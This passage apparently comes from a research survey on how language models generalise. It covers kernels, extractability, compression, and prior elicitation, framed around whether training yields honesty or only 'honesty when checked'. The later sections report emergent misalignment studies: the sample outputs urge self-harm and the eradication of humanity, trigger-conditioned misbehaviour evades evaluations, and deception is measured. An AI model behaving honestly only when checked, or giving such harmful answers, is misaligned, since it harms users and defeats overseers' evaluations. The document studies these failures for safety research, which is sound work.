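The features also suit the method because they all describe the next word. The kernel comes from gradients of the model's next-word predictions, so it should group passages that are likely to continue with similar words. Lin's results are also correlational, since the experiments did not test whether changing the model along one of these directions would change its behaviour.

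Unlike a list of concepts prepared in advance, the eigenvectors could reveal a feature that nobody had thought to look for, at least if it is important enough to appear among the top eigenvectors. People can read the passages that score highest on an eigenvector and guess what they have in common. For one direction in layer 16, all 20 of the top passages ended just before a verb in its base form, as in "Lily started to".

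### How features come to reflect the task

An empirical kernel records which inputs a network has come to treat as similar, but does not explain how training produced those similarities. The neural feature ansatz is a conjecture about this. Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W. The matrix WᵀW describes how strongly the layer responds to each direction of h. According to the ansatz,

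WᵀW ∝ (average over training examples of ∇_h f ∇_h fᵀ)^s,

where ∇_h f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to h, and s is a positive power. In other words, the layer amplifies the directions of its input that most affect the output.

In the lion example, each image can be described by two numbers, one for the animal (+1 for lion, −1 for husky) and one for the background (+1 for grass, −1 for snow). Suppose the kernel starts as the dot product of these pairs, and the training images are a husky in snow, a lion in grass and a lion in snow, labelled by animal. Regression then learns an output equal to the animal number. The gradient points along the animal direction alone, so the updated kernel ignores the background. A later task would start from similarities based on animals, which a fixed kernel cannot provide.

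If the lion in snow is removed from training, regression gives animal and background equal weight, so the updated kernel depends only on their sum. For the lion in snow this sum is zero, and its predicted output is zero before and after the update. This kind of feature learning strengthens whatever rule has already been learned, so it does not resolve the tie between the two candidate generalisations.

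Repeating these steps gives an algorithm called a recursive feature machine. Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues (2025), in *The Features at Convergence Theorem*, used it to learn the parity of up to four bits out of 50, and the learned matrix showed which bits were relevant. On 120 tabular datasets, the algorithm's average accuracy was 85.10%, compared with 83.71% for a fixed kernel.

The ansatz began as an empirical guess, and Boix-Adsera and colleagues offer a provable alternative. Let ℓ_i be the loss on example i, and let λ be the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. When training reaches a point where the gradient of the total loss is zero,

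WᵀW = −(1/nλ) Σ_i ∇_h ℓ_i h(x_i)ᵀ.

To prove the formula, let g_i be the gradient of ℓ_i with respect to the layer's output. When the total gradient is zero, λW + (1/n) Σ_i g_i h(x_i)ᵀ = 0. Multiplying on the left by Wᵀ and using the chain rule, Wᵀg_i = ∇_h ℓ_i, gives the formula. Weight decay keeps shrinking the weights, so a feature persists only if gradients from the training examples keep restoring it.

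The ansatz and the theorem usually give similar answers, but Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a case where they differ. The target was 0.02x1x2 + x3x4, and x3 and x4 were both zero in all but about one input in 100,000. The ansatz averages over typical inputs, where only x1 and x2 affect the output. But the network also had to represent the much larger x3x4 term, and most of the layer's weight was used for that term. The ansatz's prediction had a similarity below 0.068 to the actual WᵀW, while the theorem's prediction had a similarity of 0.994.

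A measure that averages gradients over ordinary inputs will miss behaviour that almost never occurs, even if the network uses most of a layer for it. This is a problem when looking for rules such as "be honest when checked". The theorem does account for such behaviour, but it requires weight decay and applies only once training has converged. In tests on image classifiers, its formula correlated poorly with the weights for most of training. The formula also contains the finished network's activations and gradients, so it helps to explain features but does not forecast them.

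### From grammar to honesty

A kernel computed after pre-training can reflect similarity in meaning, which makes the comparison of examples proposed in *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation* more realistic. But grammatical features are still far from values. Lin could label passages automatically because software can recognise the next word's part of speech. To find honesty among the eigenvectors, somebody would have to supply examples of honest and dishonest answers, as they would for a probe, a small classifier that reads a feature from a model's activations. If these examples include only questions whose answers somebody can check, "be honest" and "be honest when checked" give the same labels, so any eigenvector that matches one matches the other equally well, however good the kernel is.

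The kernel also describes only small changes to one network. If fine-tuning builds new features, the similarities computed beforehand go out of date. Recomputing them afterwards does not necessarily help with prediction, since Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that a trained network's kernel can generalise much worse than the initial one.

Researchers could test the method directly on short fine-tuning runs. They could choose questions whose answers they know, but which the information available to the model suggests nobody can check. They could use the pre-trained kernel to forecast how the model will answer these questions after fine-tuning on checkable questions alone, then run the fine-tuning and compare the model's answers with the forecast.

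## Which of two features a model relies on

Researchers can measure inductive bias without a kernel by fine-tuning a model and seeing how it generalises. In an ambiguous-training test, they train a model on examples in which two features always occur together, then test it on examples in which only one is present. CoinRun was such a test, and its two features were the coin and the right-hand end of the level.

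Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, set out the design for language models. The target feature determines the correct label, while the spurious feature usually accompanies it in training. In one of their tasks, the model must judge whether a sentence uses "ever" grammatically. The target feature is a grammatical context that permits "ever", and the spurious feature is the presence of "no" or "not" anywhere in the sentence. The two features sort sentences into four groups:

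| Group | Permitted context | "No" or "not" | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | Yes | No student who was wrong ever resigned. |
| Neither | No | No | The student who was wrong ever resigned. |
| Spurious only | No | Yes | The student who was not wrong ever resigned. |
| Target only | Yes | No | Few students who were wrong ever resigned. |

If the training data contain only the groups "both" and "neither", either feature predicts every label. Spurious-only sentences then show which feature the model relies on, because a model that relies on "not" will accept them. Researchers can also add some of these sentences, correctly labelled, to the training data as counter-examples. The smallest share of counter-examples that makes the model switch to the target feature measures how strong its bias was.

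### Representing a feature and preferring it

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, used this test to study how pre-training changes which features a model relies on. They paired each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features to make 20 ambiguous tasks. The linguistic features depend on grammar, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing". The surface features depend only on the string of characters or words, such as whether a sentence contains "the" or is in title case.

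They trained 12 versions of RoBERTa from scratch on between 1 million and 1 billion words, and also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which was trained on about 30 billion. They fine-tuned each model on a task that could be solved using either a surface feature or a linguistic feature, then tested it on sentences where the two features disagreed. The score ran from −1 for a model that always followed the surface feature to 1 for one that always followed the linguistic feature.

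A model's preference between two features is informative only if the model can learn both. Warstadt and colleagues therefore also fine-tuned every model on each feature alone. Most models did almost perfectly, including many with little pre-training. Models trained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on two of the linguistic features, and the researchers excluded the failed cases. Yet on the ambiguous tasks, every model trained on a billion words or fewer mostly relied on surface features. Only RoBERTa-base consistently preferred linguistic features, and even it relied on the surface feature much of the time.

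The models that preferred surface features differed in how many counter-examples they needed to switch to the linguistic feature. Those pre-trained on a billion words switched when counter-examples made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the training data. Those pre-trained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pre-trained on 1 million words never switched completely.

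The preference also depended on which two features were compared. Most models ignored sentence length even without counter-examples, but they relied heavily on title case. RoBERTa-base usually followed the grammatical feature even when the presence of "the" matched the labels perfectly. "Contains the word 'the'" is a very short rule, so the length of a rule in English is a poor guide to what a pre-trained model will prefer.

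### Measuring extractability in bits

This kind of test shows a model's preference only after fine-tuning. To predict it beforehand, Lovering and colleagues measured each feature's extractability, or how easily the pre-trained model can detect it. They used a method that Voita and Titov (2020) introduced in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*.

Suppose two people have the same 1,000 sentences, but only one has the labels and must send them to the other. Sending each yes-or-no label outright would cost 1,000 bits. To save bits, the sender transmits only the first few labels outright, and both people train the same classifier on them. The classifier then assigns probabilities to the next block of labels. A label to which it gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits, so confident, correct predictions are cheap. Both people retrain on all the labels sent so far, then repeat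 the procedure with the next block. The total cost is

MDL = t₁ log₂ K − Σ_i log₂ p_i(labels in block i + 1),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and p_i comes from the classifier trained on the first i blocks. Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), in *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?*, used 11 blocks, with 0.1% of the data in the first and half in the last.

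For example, 1,000 labels might be split into blocks of 10, 90 and 900. For an easy feature, the classifier might give the correct labels a probability of 0.9 after 10 examples and 0.99 after 100, for a total of 10 + 90 × 0.152 + 900 × 0.0145 ≈ 37 bits. For a hard feature, the probability might still be 0.5 after 10 examples and reach 0.9 after 100, for a total of 10 + 90 + 900 × 0.152 ≈ 237 bits. A low total therefore means the classifier learned the feature accurately from few examples.

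Many probes read frozen activations, but Lovering and colleagues trained all of the model's weights, so their minimum description length (MDL) score reflects how quickly the whole model learns a feature. For the spurious feature s, they trained the model to distinguish examples with only that feature from examples with neither feature. For the target feature t in natural language, they trained it to distinguish spurious-only examples from examples with both features, because sentences with only the target feature are often hard to construct. Their forecast uses the ratio MDL(s)/MDL(t), which is above 1 when the target feature is easier to extract.

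### Forecasting the winner

Lovering and colleagues first trained small networks from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, the ratio was about 1.26, and counter-examples making up 0.1% of the training data were enough to eliminate errors. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, the ratio was about 0.001, and the network failed to learn the rule even when counter-examples made up a large share of the training data.

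They then fine-tuned several pre-trained models on 20 pairs of features from three areas of grammar. For each pair, they found the lowest share of counter-examples at which a model's performance was nearly perfect. The rank correlation between this share and the ratio was −0.82 for BERT (a relative of RoBERTa), −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. A correlation of −1 would mean that pairs with a higher ratio always needed fewer counter-examples. In pairs with high ratios, models learned the target rule even when the training data did not favor it.

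Unlike Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' kernel experiments, these tests show which of two features a model relies on when both fit the data. How quickly the model learns each feature on its own seems to predict which one it will rely on. However, a rank correlation cannot predict how many counter-examples a new pair will need, and all the pairs tested concerned grammar. Lovering and colleagues add that they have not shown that extractability is the cause.

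### Learning from rewards

Cruz, Pona and colleagues tested whether the same relationship holds when a pre-trained model learns from rewards (*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, 2023). They gave GPT-2 the start of a film review with a short prefix and trained it to continue the text. GPT-2 earned a high reward for positive text if the prefix contained the target feature, and for negative text otherwise. A separate model scored how positive the text was.

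In one task, the prefix gave a rating out of 10, sometimes followed by the word "review". The target feature was a high rating, with a description length of 207 bits, and the spurious feature was the word, with a description length of 117 bits. The ratio of 117/207 ≈ 0.57 predicts that GPT-2 will rely on the word unless its training data includes enough counter-examples, which here are low ratings followed by "review". To avoid relying on the word, GPT-2 needed counter-examples in 5% of the training prompts, or about 1,200 of 24,576.

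The full set of sentiment tasks looks like this:

| Target feature | Spurious feature | MDL(s) | MDL(t) | Ratio | Counter-examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even number of spaces | Dash at the start | 171 | 907 | 0.19 | 50% |
| High rating | The word "review" | 117 | 207 | 0.57 | 5% |
| "Film" instead of "movie" | "A" at the start | 113 | 174 | 0.65 | 1% |
| $ sign | # sign (before the $) | 169 | 127 | 1.33 | None |
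| $ sign | # sign (after the $) | 169 | 107 | 1.58 | None |
| Dash at the start | Even number of spaces | 897 | 159 | 5.64 | None |

The order is as predicted. The last column gives the share of counter-examples at which GPT-2 earned a high reward on spurious-only prompts, where the correct response is always negative text. A model that ignores the prefix and always writes negative text would also earn a high reward on these prompts. This may have happened in the first task, because the reward on "both" prompts fell sharply with 50% counter-examples. So the 50% figure is not evidence that GPT-2 ever learned to count spaces.

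Target-only prompts never appeared in training. In the rating task, GPT-2's reward on them rose with more counter-examples, but in most of the other tasks it did not seem to infer the right behaviour. It may have learned a separate response to each of the three groups it had seen. Cruz and colleagues discarded runs in which GPT-2 did badly on "neither" prompts, reasoning that developers would not use such a model. They found similar patterns with a larger GPT-2 and with a task about toxic text, although for the larger model they reused the smaller one's description lengths.

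### Where probes mislead

Description length depends on both the model and the probe. Zhang and colleagues point out that a powerful probe can learn a feature that is barely evident in the model's representations. They therefore compared pre-trained models with RoBERTa networks that had random weights, where any feature a probe finds cannot have come from pre-training.

They also divided the total into the bits needed to describe the probe and the bits needed to correct its errors. The first part was generally smallest for the random networks, because the probe could hardly learn anything from them and so there was little to describe. Someone who looked only at that part would conclude that an untrained network makes grammar most accessible. The total can mislead too, because a probe that overfits a small block makes confident mistakes on the next one. In Lovering and colleagues' hardest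 number task, the total was nearly twice the number of bits needed to send every label outright.

A model does not necessarily use a feature that can be extracted from its representations. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found that training models not to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that two sentences agree because they share words, made those shortcuts easier to extract. This is compatible with the results of Lovering and colleagues, who measured extractability before fine-tuning to predict its effects. But it means that if a probe for deception in a finished model has a low description length, that does not prove the model deceives.

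Zhang and colleagues' results also raise a problem for the forecast. They found that most of the fall in the description length of linguistic features happened within the first 100 million words of pre-training, whereas Warstadt and colleagues saw the preference for such features emerge only between 1 billion and 30 billion words. The studies used different features, so the comparison is loose, but the extractability of linguistic features alone doesn't seem to explain why the preference emerged. Their extractability relative to surface features might explain it.

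*Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) argues more broadly that the usual definition of probing can lead to paradoxical results. It proposes treating a probe as a measure of the representation's inductive bias for a given task. This approach doesn't require naming a spurious feature, but it also doesn't directly show which of two competing features a model will rely on.

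### Preferences within a prompt

The same test can be run without changing any weights by putting the ambiguous examples in the prompt. In *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) prompted two versions of GPT-3 with 16 labelled examples that fit two rules equally well. For instance, the examples might be positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0. The model's label for a positive restaurant review then shows whether it sorts by sentiment or by topic.

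The original GPT-3 and text-davinci-002, a version trained to follow instructions, were both strongly biased toward sentiment over topic, length or punctuation. On tasks that involve pairs of texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, the original GPT-3 tended to use shallow features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002 used how the texts' meanings were related. Neither showed a clear bias between a comment's toxicity and features such as the religion it mentioned.

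Si and colleagues also tried to steer the models toward the less standard feature. Without steering, text-davinci-002 followed it in an average of 30.5% of the cases where the two rules disagreed. An instruction to use that feature raised this by 24.2 percentage points, and examples in which only that feature predicted the label raised it by 21.1. The same kind of instruction lowered the original GPT-3's figure by 2.4 points. Strong preferences were hard to shift. Text-davinci-002 kept sorting by sentiment when instructed to sort by punctuation and, in a separate test, when given examples in which only punctuation predicted the label.

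In these early studies, Warstadt, Lovering, Cruz, Si and their colleagues tested models far smaller or older than current systems. Some preferences differed even between two versions of GPT-3, so a preference measured in one model may not hold in its successor.

### How the amount of data changes the preference

A model's preferred feature can also change as its training set grows. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this by treating a network as an ideal compressor of its training labels. To send N labels with the help of a predictive model p, we have to describe the model, then correct its errors. Leaving out randomness that no model could predict, the expected cost is

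L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the model and D(p) is the number of bits it wastes per label, compared with the best possible predictions. With few examples, a small L(p) matters most. With many, a small D(p) does.

If 1% of the examples in the ambiguous-training test are counter-examples and the rest are split equally between "both" and "neither", the spurious feature is present in 50.5% of the examples and predicts the wrong label in about 2% of those. A model that uses only this feature needs about 0.07 extra bits to encode each label. If the target feature takes 1,000 more bits to describe, an ideal compressor switches to it after about 14,000 examples. With 5% counter-examples, the spurious feature requires about 0.24 extra bits per label, and the switch comes after about 4,200 examples. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on the size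 of the dataset as well as the share of counter-examples.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue. In other experiments, a watermark in the image's last column was a more reliable clue than the digit's shape, but using it required memorising many patterns.

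To estimate L(p), they trained a network on data in which only one feature was informative and added up the extra bits it used before its performance levelled off. L(p) therefore measures how quickly the network learns the feature, much like Lovering and colleagues' extractability. They then calculated the number of examples at which the feature needing the fewest total bits should change, and compared it with the number at which ordinary networks switched features. The predicted and observed numbers had a correlation of 0.976 across all their settings. Networks switched to shape after fewer examples when colour was noisier, and switched away from watermarks after more examples when the set of watermarks was larger.

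The networks changed more gradually than the theory predicts, since they could use a mixture of features near the point where they switched from one to the other. Marty and colleagues also chose features that are easy to separate, and their method needs a list of candidate features because it involves training a network on each. Within those limits, the agreement between the theory and the results is strong evidence, because the theory predicted where the change would occur as well as its direction.

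If every evaluation in training is correct, "be honest" and "be honest when checked" both fit the data perfectly, and D(p) is the same for both. The preference between them then depends entirely on L(p), however much data of this kind developers collect.

If the evaluators make predictable mistakes, more data can favor a model that predicts the evaluators over one that tracks only the truth. Suppose the evaluators mislabel 1% of answers, and the model that predicts them gets all of these labels right. The model that tracks only the truth needs at least about 0.08 more bits per label. If predicting the evaluators' mistakes takes 1,000 extra bits, a compressor favors the model that predicts the evaluators after about 12,400 examples. Friedl and colleagues proved that every optimal agent simulates the evaluator in such a case. The compression account suggests that a network might still be honest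 if it has seen too little data to become optimal.

Marty and colleagues suggest that, before fine-tuning begins, pre-training has already made complex features easier to represent. This would fit Warstadt and colleagues' results. But pre-training on human writing could make people's mistakes easier to predict as well as making the truth easier to represent.

### Drawing out a prior without choosing rivals

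All of these tests require somebody to name two features. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, borrowed a method from psychology that doesn't require this. They told GPT-4 the current age of a random man and asked how long he would live. They then drew a new age at random between 1 and the predicted lifespan, put it into a fresh prompt, and repeated this for 12 rounds. They ran 100 of these chains for each question.

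The method works if the model's answers are random draws from a Bayesian posterior. Suppose the current estimate h is a draw from the prior p(h). Drawing data d from p(d | h) produces the pair (h, d) with probability p(h)p(d | h). Drawing a new estimate from p(h | d) preserves this joint distribution, so the new estimate is also a draw from the prior. Chains that start from another distribution gradually approach the prior, because each round passes on only a little information about the starting point.

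The resulting distributions for lifespans, film takings and baking times peaked at about the same values as people's. For questions about how strongly one thing causes another, Zhu and Griffiths used the recovered prior to predict GPT-4's answers to new cases. When a cause promoted an effect, the predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the answers, compared with 0.85 for a uniform prior. When a cause prevented an effect, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.72, but the uniform prior had a slightly lower average error. These comparisons are only weak evidence that the method had found GPT-4's prior.

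*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) shows how the method can produce a false prior. In another of Zhu and Griffiths' experiments, GPT-4 was given the results of 10 coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100. Most chains ended near 0% or 100% heads, as if GPT-4's prior were that coins are completely biased.

But suppose a model has no prior and predicts the proportion it observed. After 3 heads in 10 flips, it predicts 30%. The next 10 simulated flips contain 3 heads on average, but the number varies, and once it reaches 0 or 10 it can't change. Because the average across chains stays at 3, chains that start with 3 heads end at all heads 30% of the time and at all tails 70% of the time. The procedure alone therefore produces results that look like a belief in biased coins.

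Cui and Yu address this by varying the starting value, because a genuine prior should not depend on it. Every model they tested gave consistent results on lifespans, but GPT-4o-mini failed the check on the coin task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku passed it, with estimates centred on 50% heads. GPT-4o's chains also met the criterion, ending near 100% heads from every starting point, but Cui and Yu do not regard this as a real belief about coins. The model avoided predicting zero heads, so its chains could get stuck only at 100%. The check can therefore expose a false prior, but passing it does not prove that the prior is real.

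Iterated learning is closely related to Si and colleagues' test. By Bayes' rule, examples that fit two rules equally well don't change the odds between those rules. If a model samples from its posterior, the proportion of times it follows each rule after an ambiguous prompt therefore gives the prior odds. Iterated learning extends this to every rule the model might propose.

To apply the method to honesty, researchers could show a model several exchanges with an assistant and prompt it to state the rule the assistant follows. They would then generate new exchanges from that rule and repeat the process. This might reveal candidate generalisations that nobody had listed. But it would show which rules for an assistant the model assigns high probability to while its weights are fixed. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and Zhu and Griffiths' argument does not guarantee that it favours the same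 rules.

### Honesty as one of the features

An ambiguous-training test of "be honest" against "be honest when checked" would need examples for all four groups. Each example could be a question with a proposed answer, and the two features would be whether each rule produces that answer. The rules agree on questions that somebody can check, so these questions supply only the groups "both" and "neither". The other two groups require questions that nobody seems able to check and whose honest answer is unwelcome. For these questions, the honest answer fits only the first rule, and the answer people would prefer to hear fits only the second.

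To label these answers, researchers must know what the model believes. They could restrict the test to facts that the model states reliably when nothing in the prompt favours one answer. They would also need to vary how the prompt indicates that nobody can check. If the prompt always used the same phrase, a probe would measure how easily the model detects that phrase, and the phrase may be far more extractable than the general idea of being unobserved.

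It would be essential to run Warstadt and colleagues' control experiments, training a separate copy of the model on each rule with unambiguous labels. If a copy cannot learn "be honest when checked" even from direct examples, an honest result in the main test reflects a lack of ability and is little evidence of a preference. A more capable model might behave quite differently.

Researchers would also have to compute the description lengths on separate copies of the model, because the computation needs labelled examples on which the rules disagree, and adding those examples to the main training run would favour one rule over the other. Before they could use a single ratio to forecast which rule a model will adopt, they would have to establish how the ratio relates to the adopted rule across many pairs of similar concepts in models of that kind.

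Even then, the test questions would only seem uncheckable, since the researchers know the answers. If a model can tell these questions from ones that nobody can check, it could answer honestly throughout the test and follow a different rule elsewhere. The two rules are also probably not the only ones a model could learn. In emergent misalignment, for instance, fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in a broad range of situations, which a test limited to two narrow rules could easily miss.

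## How fine-tuning spreads character traits

Emergent misalignment shows a model's inductive bias at the level of values. Betley, Warncke and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code. As Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, the model then gave harmful answers to prompts unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity. The training examples fit "write insecure code" and "do harm" equally well, but fine-tuning moved the model some way towards "do harm", the broader rule.

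Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, that he knew of no theoretical model or conceptual argument that predicted this result. His group also ran a small survey asking people to guess the outcome before they knew it, and the respondents did not expect it.

A model can also learn a narrower rule from such data. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (Hunter, Terry and colleagues, 2026) describes a control in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger. The model then misbehaved only when the trigger was present. This conditional rule resembles "be honest when checked", and a test without the trigger would miss the misbehavior. Domingues and colleagues cite similar results in which, after some attempted fixes, models passed standard evaluations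 but still misbehaved in certain contexts.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the experiments, Evans (2025) suggests that the training encourages malice in one domain and applies no opposing pressure elsewhere. This explains why the data are consistent with broad misbehaviour, but they are also consistent with narrow misbehaviour, so something else must explain why the model tends towards the broad kind. Evans also reports that the effect was stronger in the newer GPT-4.1 and appeared in models that had not yet been trained on human preferences.

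Fine-tuning on other kinds of bad advice causes at least as much misalignment as fine-tuning on bad code. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three fine-tuned models on 168 unrelated prompts, with eight answers to each. The model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, compared with 34.5% for finance and 27.3% for sports. The three models also seem to have learned something in common. Each had shifted towards the misaligned answer on nine of ten pairs of answers in a validation set, even though the medical model had written all of those answers.

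### What a misalignment rate measures

These rates depend on a second language model that acts as a judge. It usually scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

Harmless training data can produce misaligned answers by this standard. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned models on aesthetic preferences and on scatological ones, then put eight of Betley and colleagues' questions to them and collected 1,200 answers from each. Among the coherent answers, 5.88% counted as misaligned after the aesthetic training and 4.52% after the scatological training, slightly more than the 4.01% that another study found after training on bad code. The judge may be part of the problem. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (Hao and Andrews, 2026)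 describes a fiction-trained model whose literary style the judge often misclassified as misalignment.

Domingues and colleagues built a benchmark to deal with several of these problems. They fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, leaving out questions from the training domain. If a model shows a behaviour at rate r before fine-tuning and r′ afterwards, its score is

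Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r).

A rise from 60% to 80% therefore scores 0.5, because the model got worse by half as much as it could have. Twelve of the 13 datasets also had control models, which were trained on the same prompts with good answers and hardly changed. So at least on this benchmark, the shift is caused by the bad answers rather than by fine-tuning alone.

The models differed enormously:

| Model | Average shift | Shift in deception | Change in share of coherent answers |
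|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | −23.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | −11.1 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | −26.5 points |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | −14.2 points |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | −16.7 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | −12.9 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | −0.9 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | −0.1 points |

Model size does not explain the order. The result for Qwen3.8-27B may be weak evidence about its values, because the fine-tuning method could adjust the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Ministral-3-14B lost 6.7 points on capability tests, which may account for part of its shift. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once per dataset, so it is unknown how much the figures would vary between runs.

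Judges scored deception by comparing the answers with a reference answer or a known fact, so a model that has forgotten the fact can look the same as one that conceals it. Domingues and colleagues measured capability separately and think lost knowledge does not explain the shifts, though they cannot rule it out.

"Do harm" is also a poor description of what these models learned. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code gave a misalignment rate of 0.00 on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, yet discrimination rose by 0.18 on the scale above. In 68% of pairs of fine-tuned models with the same rate on those questions, at least one of the eight behaviours differed by more than 0.20. The overall rate rises with the average shift in a model's behaviour (rank correlation 0.84), but different datasets produce different mixtures of bad behaviour, so there may be no single broad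 rule whose simplicity a theory could measure.

### Training loss and the search for other solutions

If fitting the narrow data and misbehaving broadly are separate, it should be possible to get one without the other. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) looked for training runs that did this. They worked mainly with two Qwen models of 32 billion weights each, and did some runs with Microsoft's Phi-4. Their data included insecure code and bad advice on medicine, finance and car maintenance. To avoid text written by other models, they also used chemistry answers from Stack Overflow. Both the most downvoted and the most upvoted answers caused broad misalignment, though the upvoted ones caused less.

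In most cases, the better a model fitted its training data, the worse it behaved on unrelated questions, with misalignment growing roughly with the logarithm of the fall in loss. A comparison between two datasets can therefore mislead if the model has learned one of them more thoroughly, since a different learning rate could produce the same gap in misalignment.

Zhang and colleagues then tried to steer fine-tuning towards a different solution. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice many times, varying the schedule for the learning rate (the size of each training step). Some schedules lowered it smoothly, some raised it again at intervals, and others cycled it up and down. A jump in the learning rate might move the weights from one solution to another that fits the advice equally well but leaves the model better behaved elsewhere.

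To detect such a solution, they looked for pairs of runs in which the run with the lower loss also had the better alignment score, and recorded the largest gap in alignment score. The gap was 16 to 17 points out of 100 on 24 questions, but it shrank steadily as they added questions, to about 2 points on 320 questions about harmful topics and about 4 on 200 ordinary user questions. Most of the original gap was therefore probably noise. Across the schedules, the correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84 on the 320 harmful questions and 0.51 on the ordinary ones.

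This failure supports only limited conclusions, because the search covered one model and one dataset, and schedules with the same peak learning rate often had very similar loss curves. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the runs may have ended in the same solution. They also cite work by Soligo and colleagues that measures the bias more directly. It compared the general and narrow solutions and found the general one easier to reach by measures of efficiency and stability. Changing the data may be a better way to get a narrow solution than changing the schedule, since it worked in the trigger experiment and in CoinRun.

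### Predicting which questions go wrong

A fine-tuned model misbehaves more on some questions than on others. After one Qwen model was trained on insecure code, its average harmlessness score on a question about making a quick buck fell from 97 to 80. On a version of the question that used JSON, a structured data format, the score fell from 98 to 97. The score on a question about dinner party guests also fell by one point.

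One explanation is that fine-tuning weakens the model's safety training, so the model reverts to its pre-trained behaviour. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this. The misaligned model tended to score badly on the same questions as the pre-trained model, but the correlation averaged only about 0.3. On a question from somebody who has had enough of their husband, the pre-trained model scored 68 and the misaligned model 94, so fine-tuning had not restored the earlier behaviour.

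Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict the scores from the model's activations before fine-tuning. They took each question's last-layer activations, projected them onto 150 random directions and squared the results. To predict the fine-tuned model's harmlessness score on each question from these values, they fitted a linear regression that discards unhelpful inputs. It explained between 22% and 52% of the variance on questions left out of the regression, while regressions on shuffled scores explained none. In the best case, the typical error was 16.4 points, compared with 24.1 for always guessing the average.

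These results are much better than chance, but they are not quite forecasts of emergent misalignment. The regression was fitted to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so it can't make predictions until the model has been fine-tuned. It may also reflect something ordinary, such as which questions draw harmful answers from almost any model with weakened safeguards. Researchers could test for this by fitting the regression on a model trained on one dataset and using it to predict the scores of a model trained on another.

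A further experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to explaining how the misbehaviour spreads. For each question, they measured how much its activations before fine-tuning overlapped with the main directions of variation in the training prompts' activations. Questions with more overlap later shifted more like the training prompts did. In a middle layer, a curve based on the overlap explained 84% of the variation in this resemblance, compared with 3% for random directions. In the last layer, it explained only 26%. A kernel computed on the pre-trained model rests on the same idea, that training spreads to inputs the model already treats as similar. But the overlap predicts how closely a question's shift resembles that of the training prompts, not whether the answer will be harmful.

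### Directions for traits

If a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's activations, researchers can measure how the activations move along it without waiting for a judge to read the model's answers. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) called such directions persona vectors. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses a version of this method.

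1. Write five system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation) that call for the trait, and five that call for its opposite. One of the prompts for misbehaviour tells the model that it has no safety constraints.

2. Combine each prompt with 30 varied questions and record the activations in one layer just before the model answers. This gives 150 lists of numbers for the trait and 150 for its opposite.

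3. Subtract the average of one set from the average of the other, and scale the result to length 1. This is the trait's direction d.

4. During fine-tuning, record the average activation at each checkpoint and take its dot product with d.

Suppose there are only two activations, with averages of (4, 3) under the prompts for the trait and (1, −1) under the others. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives d = (0.6, 0.8). If fine-tuning moves the model's average activations from (2, 1) to (3, 2), their position along d rises from 2.0 to 3.4, a sign that the trait has grown stronger.

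We can also use the same direction to predict, before training, whether fine-tuning will push the model towards the trait. We run the model on the training answers, then on its own answers to the same questions, and compare their average positions along d. If the training answers average (3, 3) and the model's own average (2, 1), the positions are 4.2 and 2.0. Fine-tuning makes the training answers more probable, and they are further along d, so we would expect it to push the model towards the trait.

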